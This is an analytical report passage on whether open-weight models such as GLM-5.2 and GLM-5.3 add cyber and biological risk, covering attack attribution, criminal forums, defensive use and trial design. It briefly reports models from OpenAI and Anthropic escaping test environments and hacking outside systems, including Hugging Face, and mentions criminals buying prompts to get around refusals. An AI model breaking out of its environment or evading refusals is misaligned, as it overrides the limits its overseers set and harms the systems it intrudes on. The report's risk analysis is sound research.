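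Six weeks is a short time to look for harm. Victims have to discover an attack, investigate it and decide to publish what they find, and few investigations identify the model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose criminals had carried out 200 successful attacks with GLM-5.3 by October 6, victims had discovered 30% of them, and investigators had publicly traced 1% of those to the model. The expected number of known cases would be 200 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.6, and the chance of seeing none would be about 55%. Many attacks could therefore have taken place without anyone knowing that GLM-5.3 was involved.

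People would have noticed a collapse of hospitals, banks or power supplies regardless of which model caused it. Lambert's evidence therefore weakens the prediction of immediate disaster more than the prediction of a gradual rise in crime.

Later that month, companies announced so many serious vulnerabilities that people began to call it "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals on October 29 after hackers were suspected of stealing billions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

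In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on October 30. He still largely agreed with what he had written but was now nervous about it. He thought he should have defined "fine", and that it might be the wrong word for a period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works at great expense. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. He still thought open models help defenders keep up with attackers.

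The October announcements are ambiguous evidence. A vulnerability announcement means that someone has found a flaw, and often that a fix is ready. Many of the flaws that Project Glasswing's members had found with Mythos Preview would become public as companies repaired them. A wave of announcements could therefore come from defenders finding and fixing flaws, although attackers can also use each announcement to target machines that have not received the fix. Lambert considers the Binance theft weak evidence too, because criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before they had capable AI.

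He also uses Epoch's Firefox attack to show how much else a criminal needs. Someone who has built the malicious website still has to get people to visit it before Mozilla fixes the flaw, and then has to make money from the files. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees that no single task holds back most cybercrime, but he expects privately run AI agents to help with many of the tasks at once, from breaking in to moving through a victim's network. If he is right, tests that cover only attack-building miss much of the marginal risk.

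### Tracing an attack to a model

Investigators have connected at least one real attack to an open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had sent to Ukrainian officials. The program prompted a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to generate commands, then used them to collect information and files from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

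CERT-UA could identify the model as Qwen because the malware contained its name and contacted it through Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own machine and sent only the commands, the infected computer would have held no sign of the model. The case is also weak evidence of marginal risk, because a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance.

A report can identify the model correctly and still be misleading about the attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

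*GLM-5.3*, by the hosting company Donweb, reports that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model by October 6. Another reported case, apparently involving Kimi K3, came from security researchers testing an AI agent. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions it alongside cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Unlike crime victims, researchers who run such a test know which model was used.

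The victim of an attack may be unable to tell what kind of model the attacker used. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company had detailed records of what the agent did, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none.

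Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of its systems and into Hugging Face's during an internal test run without the company's usual cyber safeguards. ChinaTalk describes the episode as part of the models' training and says it lasted many weeks. The models were closed and no criminal had directed them, so a guess in mid-July that an attack this automated must come from an unrestricted open model would have been wrong.

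OpenAI could explain the attack because it had run the models itself. A company that hosts a model can search its records for a customer's requests, but when someone runs a model privately, only that person keeps such records. An attacker can also use several models for different stages of an attack, or a derivative that behaves differently from its parent model.

Published reports are therefore lopsided. Bengio and colleagues rely on analyses by AI companies for their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Saxe's examples of attacks run largely by AI also come from a company, Anthropic, reporting on the misuse of its own models. These reports show that closed models are misused, but counting them cannot show that criminals prefer closed models, because the companies see only their own customers' activity.

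### Criminal use

Criminal services have used open models for years. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing phishing emails. Its seller claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that EleutherAI released in 2021. If the seller was telling the truth, the service did not depend on the LLaMA leak. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later services that used the WormGPT name and found that one ran on an open-weight model from Mistral and the other on xAI's Grok through an API. The seller of the Grok service risked losing access if xAI noticed.

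Better open models may put some of these sellers out of business. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers can now run GLM-5.2 themselves and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Previously they might have bought a criminal chatbot, prompts for getting around refusals or a stolen account. Running the model themselves lowers their costs and removes a seller whom the police could arrest or infiltrate.

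Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes discussions on Russian-language forums within about a week of GLM-5.2's release. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint reported that hackers were talking about how easily they could get the model to help them. Forum posts show that criminals were interested and, in some cases, that the model had answered them, but they do not show that anyone used it to break into a company.

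Baker also said that many of the AI-written attacks and malicious programs researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a much larger scale. He made these comments in June, two months before GLM-5.3, which needs less help from its user. Newer models may therefore increasingly supply the skill that criminals lack.

The 411 malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub are further evidence that people build criminal tools on modified models, but they do not show how many people used the tools or what those people stole. To estimate marginal harm, researchers would need to know how many victims there were and how many the same criminals would have had without open models. Police records and insurance claims might help them count the actual victims, but even in a well-documented case they would have to guess how many there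 would have been without open models.

### Defensive use

The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender is Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in. After hosted models blocked the work, the company used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what the attacker had done and identify the stolen credentials. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The speed mattered because it had to cancel the credentials before anyone could use them again.

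The benefits of a release, like its risks, are measured by what the release added. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have used an older open model, asked a provider for special access or done more of the work by hand. It would probably have finished the investigation, but later. GLM-5.2 therefore saved it some days and let it keep stolen passwords and attack records inside the company. A small company without powerful hardware would have had to rent machines to run GLM-5.2, or might not have been able to run it at all.

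Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Even if providers approved incident responders in advance, some companies would never send their passwords and attack records to an outside provider.

Defenders also use open models for more routine work. The security company Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 on investigating attacks and called it the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want results close to those of the leading closed models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it launched a service that uses the model to scan software for flaws. The low prices that AISI measured also help defenders, because a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program can afford a $6 task more easily than a $15 one.

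These benefits are easier to document than the harms, because companies have good reason to publicize attacks they stopped with a model, while criminals have good reason to hide their use of one. Hugging Face and Z.ai also gain from good publicity for open models. The public record may therefore overstate the benefits of open weights relative to the harms, just as providers' misuse reports may make the balance look worse for closed models than it is.

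Attackers can benefit from a new model sooner than defenders do, because fixes take time to reach users. Over several years defenders may gain more, because each program has a limited number of serious flaws. AISI describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare.

### Biological risk

Biological risk is harder to measure than hacking risk. A tester can let a model carry out a complete cyberattack on a copy of the target, but a biology test has to stop well short of making a weapon. Researchers therefore rely on written questions, plans that experts grade, and laboratory work with harmless materials.

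Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several companies had added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. The companies acted as a precaution, so the added safeguards are not evidence that the models would have helped.

If an open-weight model had produced the same uncertain result, its developer would have had fewer ways to reduce the risk.

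Testing an ordinary assistant cannot show what a modified version could do, because refusals may hide useful knowledge and fine-tuning can add more. The best direct evidence on biology is still OpenAI's 2025 test of a version of gpt-oss that it modified itself, but that test covered only one model, and more capable open-weight models have appeared since.

An experiment on marginal risk would need at least three groups of beginners: one with only the internet, one with the released model and one with a modified copy. It would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of people using only the internet completed a difficult laboratory task and the modified model raised this to 10%. Researchers would need about 430 people in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A trial with 50 people in each would probably find no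 significant difference, even though the modified model doubled the success rate.
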